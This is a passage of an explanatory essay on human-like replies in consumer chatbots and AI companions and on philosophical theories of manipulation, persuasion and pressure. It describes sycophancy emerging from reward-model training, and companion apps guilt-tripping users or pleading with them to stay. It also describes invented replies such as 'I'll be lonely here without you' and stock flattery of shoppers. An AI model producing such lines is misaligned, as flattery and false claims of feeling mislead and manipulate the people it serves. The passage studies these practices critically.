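# Human-like responses, manipulation and fitness for purpose in consumer AI systems

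## Machines that answer as people do

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa do this aloud, and AI companions such as Replika and Character.AI play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. All of these are *consumer-facing systems*, which members of the public use directly and for their own purposes, whether they give money, personal data or attention in return. The company that offers such a system and earns from it is its *provider*. Most of these products now run on a large language model, which is software that produces text piece by piece, using patterns derived from an enormous body of human writing.

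These systems rarely give only the bare answer. Someone who tells a chatbot about a failed driving test will usually get some sympathy before the advice on reverse parking, and perhaps a question about nerves. A reply shaped to a person's feelings, needs and social expectations is a *human-centred response*. Such responses can make a product easier and more pleasant to use, but they can also lead people to stay longer, spend more or disclose more than they meant to. At some point this becomes manipulation, a term whose definition is disputed.

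### What goes into a human-like reply

Six ingredients recur:

- ordinary language, including the pronoun "I";
- a name and a voice, sometimes a face;
- turn-taking, with pauses and follow-up questions, often in a window that looks like a messaging app;
- expressed sympathy;
- memory of the user, so that a detail from last week comes back in today's conversation;
- apparent vulnerability, meaning wording which suggests that the machine can be lonely, hurt or disappointed.

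*Chatbots Are Not People*, a report by the US consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen, has a longer list that includes even the "um" and "uh" of a synthetic voice. According to the report, businesses could remove every item on the list.

According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (Klenk, 2025), coherent and responsive text invites people to take it as coming from someone, whether or not they think anyone is there. The philosopher Michael Klenk coined the term "experience-as-real" for this effect.

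In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots show 14 human-like behaviours. Ten concern what a model claims or implies about itself, such as having emotions, desires, a childhood or a body. The other four concern the user: empathy, validation (treating the user's feelings and opinions as legitimate), claims to share the user's experience, and open talk of friendship or romance. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024, made by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and three language models labelled the replies.

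The four models had similar profiles, dominated by relationship-building. Validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's messages. Most of the 14 behaviours tended to first appear in the second turn or later, so a single-turn test would miss a good deal. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,101 people, who found the system with many of these behaviours more human-like than the one with few. The count for empathy is the least reliable, since human raters agreed on whether a message showed it only 56% of the time.

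Users notice more mundane things. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes and then asked what had made it seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than one in 200 brought up consciousness. Yet 75% of the same people marked the chatbot as conscious, or somewhat so, on a rating scale. People seem to attribute a mind to a chatbot when asked about it directly, but to respond in practice to how quickly and considerately it replies.

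In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the same team varied how human-like the chatbot was. The most human-like version scored about 0.4 of a point higher for human-likeness, and engagement often rose too. A design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another. The chats were short and on harmless subjects, so they provide little evidence about the effects of confiding in a companion chatbot for months.

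*Human-centred design* is a way of working rather than a style of reply. Designers find out what users need, build for that, and test the result with the people who will use it. The result may be as curt as a railway timetable, and a warm reply may come from a firm that never asked what its users needed. Alberts (2024), in *Designing Social Actors*, an Oxford thesis, criticises a design culture that treats users as things to "predict, steer and optimise", and that culture has produced plenty of chatty, friendly software. A reply can therefore sound human while serving the provider, as when a companion app answers a goodbye with a plea to stay.

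### ELIZA and the polite computer user

People confided in machines long before language models. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) described a program he had written at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats the patient's own words as questions. The program scanned each sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and inserted the pieces into a template. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me", kept the word between them and produced "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it replied with a generic remark or used something the user had typed earlier.

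The therapist's role was a shrewd choice because it led users to credit the program with understanding it lacked. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a reason for asking, rather than that the doctor has never heard of boats.

The story that made ELIZA famous appeared the following year in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967). Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build the program and knew what it was, asked to try it. After a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He first offered this as a sign of how well the illusion held, but by 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

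The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is thin evidence for how heavily it has been relied on. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched the MIT archives for the woman, point out that later writers tend to merge her with the "young lady" of Weizenbaum's published sample conversation. The wording of that conversation also changed between an archive copy of March 1965 and the printed version. They suspect that the young lady may be a composite, though they accept that the secretary did use the program. It also matters that Weizenbaum told newcomers to pretend they were talking to a psychiatrist. The story still shows that someone who knew better could want privacy with the program, but not how often this happens.

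In the 1990s Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, at Stanford University, tested experimentally whether people respond to computers as they do to other people. Their thesis, "Computers Are Social Actors", was that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even while denying that they do. The classic test was based on the fact that people tend to rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher is the one asking. Nass and his colleagues had students take a lesson and a quiz on a computer, which then displayed praise for its own teaching, and asked them to rate it. Students who rated it on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who rated it on an identical computer in the next room.

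The original experiment had only ten students in each group. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated it with 132 people and got 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that computers that behaved socially were strange in 1994 and are ordinary now, so people have stopped being polite to them and will in time stop being polite to chatbots too. That may be right, but the original result could also have been a fluke of a small sample, and, as Heyselaar notes, today's students may assume that the two computers share data. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that heavy and light users of AI rated their chatbot about equally human-like, whereas a fading novelty effect would predict lower ratings from heavy users.

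In the replication, as in the original study, the computer had no name or voice and never used "I". A chatbot has all of these, which is one reason *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the original finding will hold for chatbots. However, *One size fits all?*, a study of behaviour towards robots, cites experiments in which people cooperated more readily with other people than with machines. Together, these findings suggest that people respond socially to machines that give social cues, but less fully than they respond to each other.

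### Which cues people resent

In August 2022, Alberts, Lyngs and Van Kleek surveyed 80 adult smartphone owners, mostly in Britain, Canada and Ireland, about times when an automated system had spoken to them in a way they disliked (*Computers as Bad Social Actors*, 2024). Eleven of them then switched on their app notifications for a week, kept a diary of the ones that bothered them (125 entries), and took part in interviews and workshops. From this material, the researchers identified four tactics that people found manipulative or pressuring.

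| Tactic | What it looked like | Survey respondents | Diary entries | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing on emotions | "Sorry to see you go"; making users feel bad for ignoring an app | 21% | 10% | 5 of 11 |
| Being pushy | Orders, capital letters, repeated nagging | 26% | 20% | 1 of 11 |
| "Mothering" | The tone of a worried parent | 8% | 5% | 6 of 11 |
| Passive aggression | Sarcasm, hints of disappointment | 6% | 0% | 0 of 11 |

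The reasons people gave are more informative than the percentages, which do not measure how common the tactics are because the survey asked for bad experiences and the sample was small. Everyone knew that a person had scripted the messages, but some were affected by them anyway. "I anthropomorphise more than I would like," wrote one, who felt sad when ignoring an app and resented feeling that way: "But I WANT to be able to ignore my phone". Others objected that it is false to say an app "misses" its user.

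One respondent felt bad at a phone's bedtime reminder, even though it was presumably meant only to encourage sleep. A game company used the same parental tone for its own benefit, showing a worried face, asking about stress and suggesting a break to play. Many complaints had nothing to do with manipulation. Half the respondents described messages that were simply tactless, such as a notification telling a diarist that he had reached 73% of his step goal on the day he first climbed a mountain.

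These findings date from a few months before ChatGPT, and most of the lines that irritated people were canned. A third or more of respondents disliked machines that were obviously faking care. Language models fake it far less obviously, so people may now feel less of the irritation that used to put them on their guard.

### How the warmth gets in

Part of the warmth in a language model's responses comes from its training text. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of human writing, much of which shows people consoling, flattering and arguing with each other. At this stage it has no fixed style and can continue a love letter or a legal brief equally well.

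Developers use human ratings to shape how a language model replies. In the basic method, raters see two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, is trained on many thousands of these choices to give each reply a score, *r*. Under a standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores give a 50% chance and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The developers then adjust the language model over many rounds to produce replies with higher scores, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the original model.

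The model therefore learns to give replies that raters like, which may not be the replies that help users. Raters judge a reply without seeing whether the person later slept, paid the debt or rang a friend. If they favour kind replies over cold ones, the model becomes kinder, and if they favour agreement over correction, it becomes more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its answers less accurate.

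Providers still largely decide how warm a product is, because training is supplemented by standing instructions that they write and the model receives before every conversation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made their sociable and matter-of-fact chatbots largely by changing those instructions.

### Who uses these systems, and who pays

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues estimate that over a billion people use platforms such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. OpenAI announced in 2025 that ChatGPT alone had passed 800 million weekly users, a figure Claypool (2026) repeats in *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for Public Citizen.

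Companion apps are a much smaller market. Claypool cites market data showing 337 revenue-earning companion products worldwide, with 118 million downloads in 2024 and a projected income of just over $120 million by the end of 2025. Character.AI has claimed 20 million monthly users, and Claypool puts its average daily use as high as 93 minutes, 18 minutes more than TikTok's. In a 2025 Common Sense Media survey of more than 1,000 American teenagers, nearly three-quarters had used an AI companion, and about a third had discussed something important or serious with one instead of with a person.

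Claypool argues that providers gain from more users, longer sessions and more personal disclosure. He writes as a campaigner, but his reasoning is sound enough. The incentives depend on how a provider earns money. Advertising rewards time most directly, because a longer conversation has room for more advertisements and reveals more about what to advertise. In-app purchases, such as extra messages or a new outfit for a character, make each session another chance to sell. Under a flat subscription, an extra hour of talk brings in no money and adds to the provider's computing costs. Subscription providers profit from renewals instead, and people renew what they have grown attached to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had become attached to it protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying users.

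Up to three parties have a stake in a reply. The user wants help, company or amusement, on terms they would accept on reflection. The provider wants revenue and a returning customer. Often a third party, such as an advertiser or a shop, pays to reach the user. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, was referring to such third parties when he warned companies about advertising through generative AI. Public Citizen quotes him as saying that these tools have a "built-in advantage of tapping into unearned human trust".

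The interests of the user and the company can coincide for long periods. A learner may want to practise French every day, and the company wants the learner to open its app every day. Their interests conflict when the app sends a notification after the learner has had enough for the evening, or when the tutor recommends a phrasebook whose publisher paid for the recommendation.

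## What separates manipulation from persuasion, pressure and deception

The evening notification and the sponsored phrasebook recommendation both steer the learner. The notification is a nag whose purpose the learner can see, while the recommendation looks like a teacher's honest opinion. People might call either one manipulative, and since the late 1970s philosophers have tried to work out what, if anything, such cases have in common.

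Philosophers disagree about what separates manipulation from persuasion, pressure and deception. The fullest survey is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026. Noggle, who has proposed one of the competing theories, separates the question of how to recognise manipulation from the question of what is wrong with it. The two are connected because a very wide definition makes any moral verdict hard to believe. If manipulation included all influence other than reasoning and force, and were always wrong, it would be wrong to dress up for a job interview.

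Four invented replies are useful for comparing the theories.

- **The warning.** A man of sixty tells a health chatbot that his chest has felt tight for an hour and that he means to sleep it off. It replies, "This may be a heart attack, and people die waiting for it to pass. Call an ambulance now."
- **The companion.** A user tells an AI companion that she is off to meet friends. It replies, "Have fun. I'll be lonely here without you."
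- **The compliment.** A shopper asks a shopping assistant about an expensive coat. It replies, "You have wonderful taste", as it does to every shopper about every coat.
- **The nag.** On Sunday a user asked his fitness coach to pester him until he went running. On Thursday evening it sends its fourth message: "Still on the sofa? Shoes on."

We assume that in each case somebody at the company wrote the line and knew what it would do. It is harder to say whether software can manipulate people when nobody meant it to.

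### Threats, lies and open reasons

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons that they can examine for themselves. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate it with the manager of a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. She can point out that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late hours would bring in more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Either way, she is open about what she wants and the staff decide. If she threatens them with a gun, she coerces them by leaving them only one acceptable option. They can still use their judgement, because they understand the threat and choose to comply, whereas manipulation, on this view, interferes with how people make decisions.

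A person lies when he asserts what he believes to be false, even if nobody believes him. He deceives people only if he leaves them with a false belief. If the manager's gun is a convincing fake, she deceives her staff about their options. Susser and colleagues would call that manipulation too, as they would nearly all deception.

Cohen (2023) argues in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* that manipulation and deception only partly overlap. In one of his examples, a drug company knows that people associate blue with calm, so it makes its tranquillisers blue. The public buys more of them than of a rival's orange pills and wrongly thinks them stronger. The company has exploited a psychological quirk without asserting anything. For Cohen, keeping quiet about one's aims counts as deception only under certain conditions, such as when people clearly expect to be told.

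The companion's line is false if, as most people suppose, the app feels nothing. The other three replies may contain no false statements. "You have wonderful taste", for example, is presumably true of a fair number of its readers.

### Influence that people do not notice

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". The influence must escape the person's awareness, or defeat the ordinary assumptions people use to work out what others are up to, and the influencer must intend this. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in people's reasoning, but only hiddenness is strictly necessary.

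Their strongest example is an advertisement timed to a teenager's low moments. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how the company could tell when young users felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook denied offering to target advertisements this way. If a company did so, few of the teenagers would know why an advertisement had reached them at that moment, so most could not take the reason into account when responding to it.

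Two examples show how much the definition depends on awareness. In the first, you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends parade the finest ones in front of you. Susser and colleagues consider this only temptation, because you can see what your friends are doing and choose whether to resist. In the second, friends who know that you worry about your weight quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where you will come across them. This counts as manipulation, even though you stay sober as you wanted to.

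The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say exactly what has to be out in the open, such as whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology of disgust. Susser and colleagues answer that a rough understanding is enough, and smokers can tell that the health authorities want to put them off smoking. But if the alcohol lobby had secretly bribed officials to print the pictures, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden. By the same standard, the heart warning is not hidden influence, and neither is the nag, which the user requested himself.

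Guilt trips are much harder to fit into the view that manipulation is hidden. Cohen describes a mother who objects to something trivial that is none of her business. She reminds her grown daughter how hard it was to bring her up and asks, "how can you do this to me?" The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing, but the guilt trip still works. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing either. Yet guilt trips and nagging are among the first things people mention when they talk about manipulation.

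Susser and colleagues accept the consequence and deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. They argue that if the target cannot resist, the guilt-tripper has coerced her, and if she can resist but does not, she has been moved by bad reasons. Cohen disputes the first half of this argument, which another philosopher, Radim Bělohrad, also relies on. If irresistible open seduction were coercion, an adulterer could clear himself in a divorce court by showing that somebody had openly seduced him. Drug companies also send attractive sales representatives to doctors, who know why the representatives have come but prescribe the drugs anyway, and nobody would say that these doctors had been coerced.

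The second half is also unsatisfying, because it treats the mother's reproach much like the manager's remark about summer shoppers, as just another consideration for the listener to weigh. That misses what the daughter resents. Hiddenness is a common and useful sign of manipulation, but manipulation seems to involve more than that.

Whether the companion's line is manipulation by this definition therefore depends on what the user understands. If she recognises it as the company's way of keeping her in the app, it is an open guilt trip and not manipulation. If she thinks the companion is expressing a feeling, the company has hidden its influence behind that apparent feeling. Likewise, the compliment is manipulation if the shopper takes it for an opinion, but not if the shopper recognises it as sales patter.

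### Tricking people into a fault

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) starts from the idea that a manipulator leads people astray. He describes three "psychological levers", belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person further from these ideals, as the manipulator sees them.

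The classic manipulator is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who drops hints, makes a mislaid handkerchief look like evidence, and stirs up groundless jealousy. Noggle's account also covers some fairly open tactics. In another of his examples, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing the restaurant, and Hansel sulks when it is Gretel's turn. She already knows what he wants, but he is trying to make his wishes more prominent in her mind than they should be on her night.

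By this standard, the companion's line is manipulative in two ways. It encourages a false belief, and it makes the app's supposed loneliness prominent in a decision that should be about the user and her friends. The compliment does the same to a lesser degree, because it presents a stock phrase as a judgement and brings vanity into a decision that should depend on price and fit. Frightening a user about a possible heart attack is not manipulative, because fear is the right response. The nag moves its user towards the ideal by strengthening his desire to do what he already thinks best.

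Charm and peer pressure are harder to explain as trickery. A boy who smokes because his friends will otherwise drop him may have no false beliefs, and his fear of losing them is justified. Someone who agrees to a favour because a charming colleague asked need not have made a mistake either, since wanting to please a likeable person is not obviously a fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both tactics as manipulation but acknowledges that they do not seem to involve trickery.

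Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, adds the objection that some manipulators act for what they take to be the target's good and try to bring about the conduct they think reasonable. These manipulators are not aiming at any fault, at least in what the person ends up doing.

### Pressure short of force

A third group of theories treats manipulation as a form of pressure, like peer pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced he needs it, but he takes it because he is intimidated and wants to stay on good terms with the doctor. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between convincing people and forcing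 them.

The companion applies pressure much as the doctor does, by making someone's distress a penalty for leaving. The heart warning does not, because it reports a danger and imposes no penalty of its own. The compliment exerts hardly any pressure, so the theory seems incomplete here. It would also leave out most of Iago's manipulation. However, most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure present it as one form of manipulation among others.

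The theory also counts too many things as manipulation. Four such messages in a week are mild pressure, but it would be strange for the runner to complain that his coach had manipulated him, because he chose that pressure while he was thinking clearly, for times when he wouldn't be. The idea of pressure alone doesn't account for this choice, so a defender of the theory would have to add a condition about consent.

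In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence by deception or by "playing on a supposed weakness". He had started with pressure as a separate third item, but dropped it because he thought pressure manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will make the person give in. The definition covers the mother, who knows her daughter's weak spots, and the compliment, which plays on vanity. Whether it covers the nag is less clear. A plain reminder doesn't play on a weakness, but "Still on the sofa?" may work because the user cannot bear to look lazy.

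Rudinow's own best-known case fits the definition poorly. In Noggle's retelling (*Manipulation in Politics*, 2021), a man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic to admit him for the night, and the admitting officer refuses. Smith climbs a water tower, the police talk him down, and they bring him back and ask the clinic to keep him under observation, which it does. Smith has fooled the police. He has also outmanoeuvred the officer, but she knows exactly what he is doing. It is hard to say what her weakness was, unless having to listen to the police counts as one. Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which works on a person's state of mind, from situational manipulation, which changes the person's circumstances. Most chatbot replies that manipulate do so psychologically. An app that hid its cancel button would be closer to situational manipulation.

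A definition that joins trickery and pressure with "or" also leaves open why one word covers both. Noggle's most recent answer, in a 2025 book which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, is that both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling. Pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent buys the phone just to get some peace. This would explain why nagging the runner isn't manipulative, since it helps him follow his better judgement. The account fits less well when giving in is sensible, as with the boy with the cigarette, who may judge correctly that he would rather smoke than be alone.

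### Good reasons used as levers

Gorin argues that a manipulator need not bypass or subvert the victim's capacity to reason, though many philosophers have held otherwise. In an example called Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, he spends those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and facts you can check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Every belief he gave you was true, and you were right to rely on him. But if you later read about his plan in his diary, you would conclude that he had been manipulating you.

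In a second example, a presidential candidate cares only about global warming. She knows voters do not share her concern, so she adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well and wins. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies are also the right ones. The voters chose for good reasons, but he still thinks she manipulated them, because she used those reasons only for their effect. In later work he defines manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", meaning that the manipulator would have used a bad argument just as readily if it had worked better.

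This matters for products that earn trust over months, because an assistant could give honest advice all year so that people would believe one profitable recommendation in December. However, the example shows less than Gorin wants it to, since someone can reasonably object to the whole plan without thinking that the earlier sound advice was itself manipulation. His view also makes the verdict depend heavily on motive. The heart warning is blameless if the writer chose the words because they were true and urgent, but the same words become suspect if the writer would have been just as willing to frighten the man with a falsehood, even though they are no less likely to save his life.

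Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, again places the fault in the victim's response. People can recognise features of the world as reasons to act. A manipulator intentionally interferes with this capacity, so that someone either fails to do what he has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The interference works through the person's own thinking, so hitting him on the head would not be manipulation, even though it would also stop him from acting on his reasons. Tom Sawyer manipulates his friends by faking enthusiasm for painting the fence, from which they draw the natural conclusion and decide for themselves to paint it.

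The clause about wrong reasons helps explain the problem with the compliment. Even if the coat is warm, well made and worth the money, something has gone wrong if the shopper buys it because a machine complimented her taste. The companion's user makes a simpler mistake when she stays at home to comfort something that doesn't need comforting.

Renzo does not claim that this account covers every kind of manipulation. He sets aside cases in which someone creates a real new reason by changing the circumstances, as soldiers do when they hide behind civilians. Much open pressure works this way. A friend who really will sulk for a week if you refuse has given you a real reason to give in. The nag also gives its user such a reason, because running will stop the messages, but the user set this up himself.

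Renzo's and Gorin's accounts also share a difficulty. "Reasons" may refer to what would serve people's interests, what they believe would serve them, or what morality requires, and these can conflict. If a theory doesn't define which reasons count, judging cases with it is partly guesswork.

### Where the accounts agree

The table shows whether each reply counts as manipulation, on the assumption that its author knew what it would do.

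| Account | Warning | Companion | Compliment | Nag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | If the user misses its purpose | If the shopper takes it as an opinion | No |
| Trickery (Noggle) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deception or weakness (Rudinow) | No | Yes | Yes | If it plays on a weakness |
| Failing to track reasons (Gorin) | Depends on motive | Yes | Yes | Depends on motive |
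| Interfering with the response to reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The companion's line counts as manipulation on almost every account, and the warning does not. Whether a message sounds friendly or frightening is therefore a poor guide to whether it is manipulative. The accounts differ most over flattery and over pressure that the user has invited, both of which are common in consumer products.

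Some philosophers have stopped looking for a single definition of manipulation. In a 2025 book, Shlomo Cohen treats it as a cluster of features, such as exploiting a vulnerability or concealing a purpose, that cases have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practical ethics, identifying the feature that provoked the complaint and asking whether it is objectionable often matters more than settling the definition. This is sensible advice for designers, because a team that cannot agree on whether the companion's line is manipulation can still agree that it is false and makes people feel guilty about seeing their friends.

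Dowding and Oprea (2024), in *Manipulation in politics and public policy*, also treat manipulation as a matter of degree, and propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure it. The name suggests asking whether a reply would still work if its author explained why he chose it. The heart warning would still work, but the compliment probably wouldn't once the shopper learned that every shopper gets it. Passing such a test would not prove that a reply isn't manipulative, since the daughter already knows everything and still gives in to her mother.

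### Nudges and the crowded subway car

A nudge is a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes what people do, without removing any option or much changing what the options cost. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the term, give the example of a cafeteria that puts healthier food where people will reach for it first. Susser and colleagues hold that a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a weakness. By that test, most of the nudges Thaler and Sunstein recommend are not manipulative, and a nutrition label clearly isn't. Susser and colleagues are less sure about Minnesota's attempt to shame people into paying their taxes by telling residents that 90% of them paid. The figure was true, but its purpose may not have been clear.

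Framing is the awkward case because it can change a person's decision without any false statement. Gorin imagines a ninety-year-old woman who insists on a costly treatment that her doctor has already decided not to give her. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she "refuses" the treatment and stays on good terms with him.

Defenders of nudging reply that some framing is unavoidable. A doctor has to choose which figure to give first, and a cafeteria has to put something at eye level. Similarly, every chatbot reply has an opening and a tone, and even a flat tone affects people. If such influence is bound to happen, they argue, nobody can be at fault for choosing it deliberately.

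The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into each other. As the doors close, Jones bumps a rival for the same job out onto the platform. He is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable.

The reply shows that influence can be wrong even when some influence is unavoidable, but not that every deliberate choice of framing is manipulative. Passengers in a packed carriage can still take care where they put their elbows, and a doctor can order two figures to help the patient understand them. Jones is at fault because of his purpose and the effect on his rival. A company likewise has to give its chatbot some way of saying goodbye, but it can avoid choosing the one that makes people feel worst about leaving.

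### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. Hardly anyone would say he should have let the bomb go off rather than manipulate her.

The case leaves two milder positions open. Manipulation might be *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action, though other considerations can outweigh it. Or it might be only *prima facie* wrong, meaning that there is a presumption against it that sometimes disappears altogether. If the interrogator could find the bomb just as quickly by honest means, he would have a moral reason to do so on the first view but might have none on the second. Marcia Baron combines the two. She thinks a feint in football is not wrong at all, while manipulation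 outside such settings usually is, though a greater good may still justify it.

Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, rejects even the *pro tanto* view. He argues that none of the features that might make manipulation wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. Part of this disagreement is about what "manipulation" means. Cohen uses the word broadly enough to include some harmless conduct, such as soothing another person's insecurities to help a conversation along. People who use "manipulative" as a criticism have a narrower range of conduct in mind.

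The philosopher Sophie Gibert goes further than Cohen, arguing in a 2023 article that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, never in itself. Her examples include a saleswoman who shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap, and a basketball player who taunts an opponent into taking bad shots. Both make someone reason worse, but she thinks neither does wrong.

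*Manipulation in Work and Play* (Parmer, 2024), an unpublished reply, defends the idea that manipulation is wrong by default. Parmer points out that many people do object to sales tricks, so the examples are weaker than they look. Where such tactics are acceptable, the conventions of a competition can explain why. He also thinks that Gibert assumes rights that suit her argument. In one of her cases, Molly wants Tom, who is not tall, to give up on Sue, so she tells him truthfully that Sue has only ever dated tall men. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer doubts that any theory could include that right but not a right against manipulation.

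The point about conventions also applies to machines. A basketball player knows that her opponent will try to unsettle her, and most shoppers expect some flattery from a sales assistant. A person confiding in a companion app has no comparable warning. If sales talk is defensible because everyone knows the convention, that defence applies to a compliment only when shoppers recognise it as sales talk, and it barely applies to companion apps.

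### What makes it wrong

Manipulators often want money, obedience or time that their targets would be better off keeping. But people object to manipulation even when it does them good, so such losses cannot be all that is wrong with it. This is the reason for distinguishing process harm, which is done to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) makes a similar contrast, arguing that online manipulation can cost people money but that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, roughly the ability to make decisions that they can recognise as their own.

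Sarah Buss has argued that manipulation has little to do with loss of autonomy, because manipulators do not take away people's power to choose and usually depend on it. Renzo supports this with three versions of a story in which Bianca has excellent evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb, though he is not. In the first, Al has faked the evidence because he dislikes Clint. In the second, the evidence comes from an optical illusion. In the third, Al has made an honest mistake and passes the evidence on in good faith. Bianca reasons equally well in all three. If the illusion leaves her autonomy intact, it is hard to see how Al's trick destroys it.

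One reply is that autonomy includes being able to reach one's own goals, which false beliefs and pressure both hinder. That is fair, but honest mistakes hinder it just as much, so the reply does not explain what is special about the first version. Manipulation also seems to protect autonomy in some cases. For example, a friend might manipulate a woman into keeping to her decision to leave an abusive partner when she is tempted to go back. Most people would forgive the friend but still think it better if he had found an honest way to do it.

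A third explanation is disrespect, and it fits both stories better. Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator cares about reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers", and so he treats a person as something to operate. In later work, Renzo argues that the manipulator insults the victim by taking over the victim's own judgement and using it for his ends. This distinguishes Al's trick from the optical illusion, because Bianca's mind works equally well in both, but somebody uses it only in the trick. Disrespect also explains why the friend's good intentions do not quite clear him, since he decided for the woman that she would carry out her own decision.

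Sunstein (2025) argues in *Evaluating Manipulation* that manipulation is wrong both on Kantian grounds, because it insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, and on welfare grounds, because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. The harm to welfare varies. A companion that keeps someone at home every weekend does her serious damage, while a compliment that sells a good coat to someone who can afford it does almost none. Manipulation can also be disrespectful when it benefits the person. If the fitness coach invented a jealous rival to get its user running, it might well improve his health, but he had asked for nagging, and he would be right to feel that the company had made a fool of him.

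## Whether a machine can manipulate without intending to

The fitness company that invents a jealous rival does so on purpose. In many current products, nobody writes the individual lines. A language model produces them, and training has made some kinds of line more likely than others. Suppose a companion app came to produce "I'll be lonely here without you" because users who read it tended to stay, and nobody at the company asked for the line or noticed it. The line affects the user just as it would if an employee had written it, but it is less clear that anyone has manipulated her.

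### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue that machines do not manipulate anyone, because manipulating people requires an intention to influence them and machines have no intentions. On this view, talk of manipulative algorithms is either a figure of speech or a complaint about the people who run them.

Most definitions of manipulation support the premise about intention. For Renzo, a manipulator interferes with people intentionally, and for Noggle, a manipulator tries to lead them astray. The legal scholar Joshua Krook, in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), names three components of manipulation: an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so, and some way of denying it afterwards.

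Philosophers include intention in their definitions of manipulation because people often affect each other by accident. A very tall man, for example, may intimidate others without meaning to. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, by the philosophers Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson, describes a man called Daniel who feels a sudden desire, set off by another person, to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The desire bypasses Daniel's rational thinking, but the other person has not manipulated him. A definition based only on effects would wrongly count this as manipulation.

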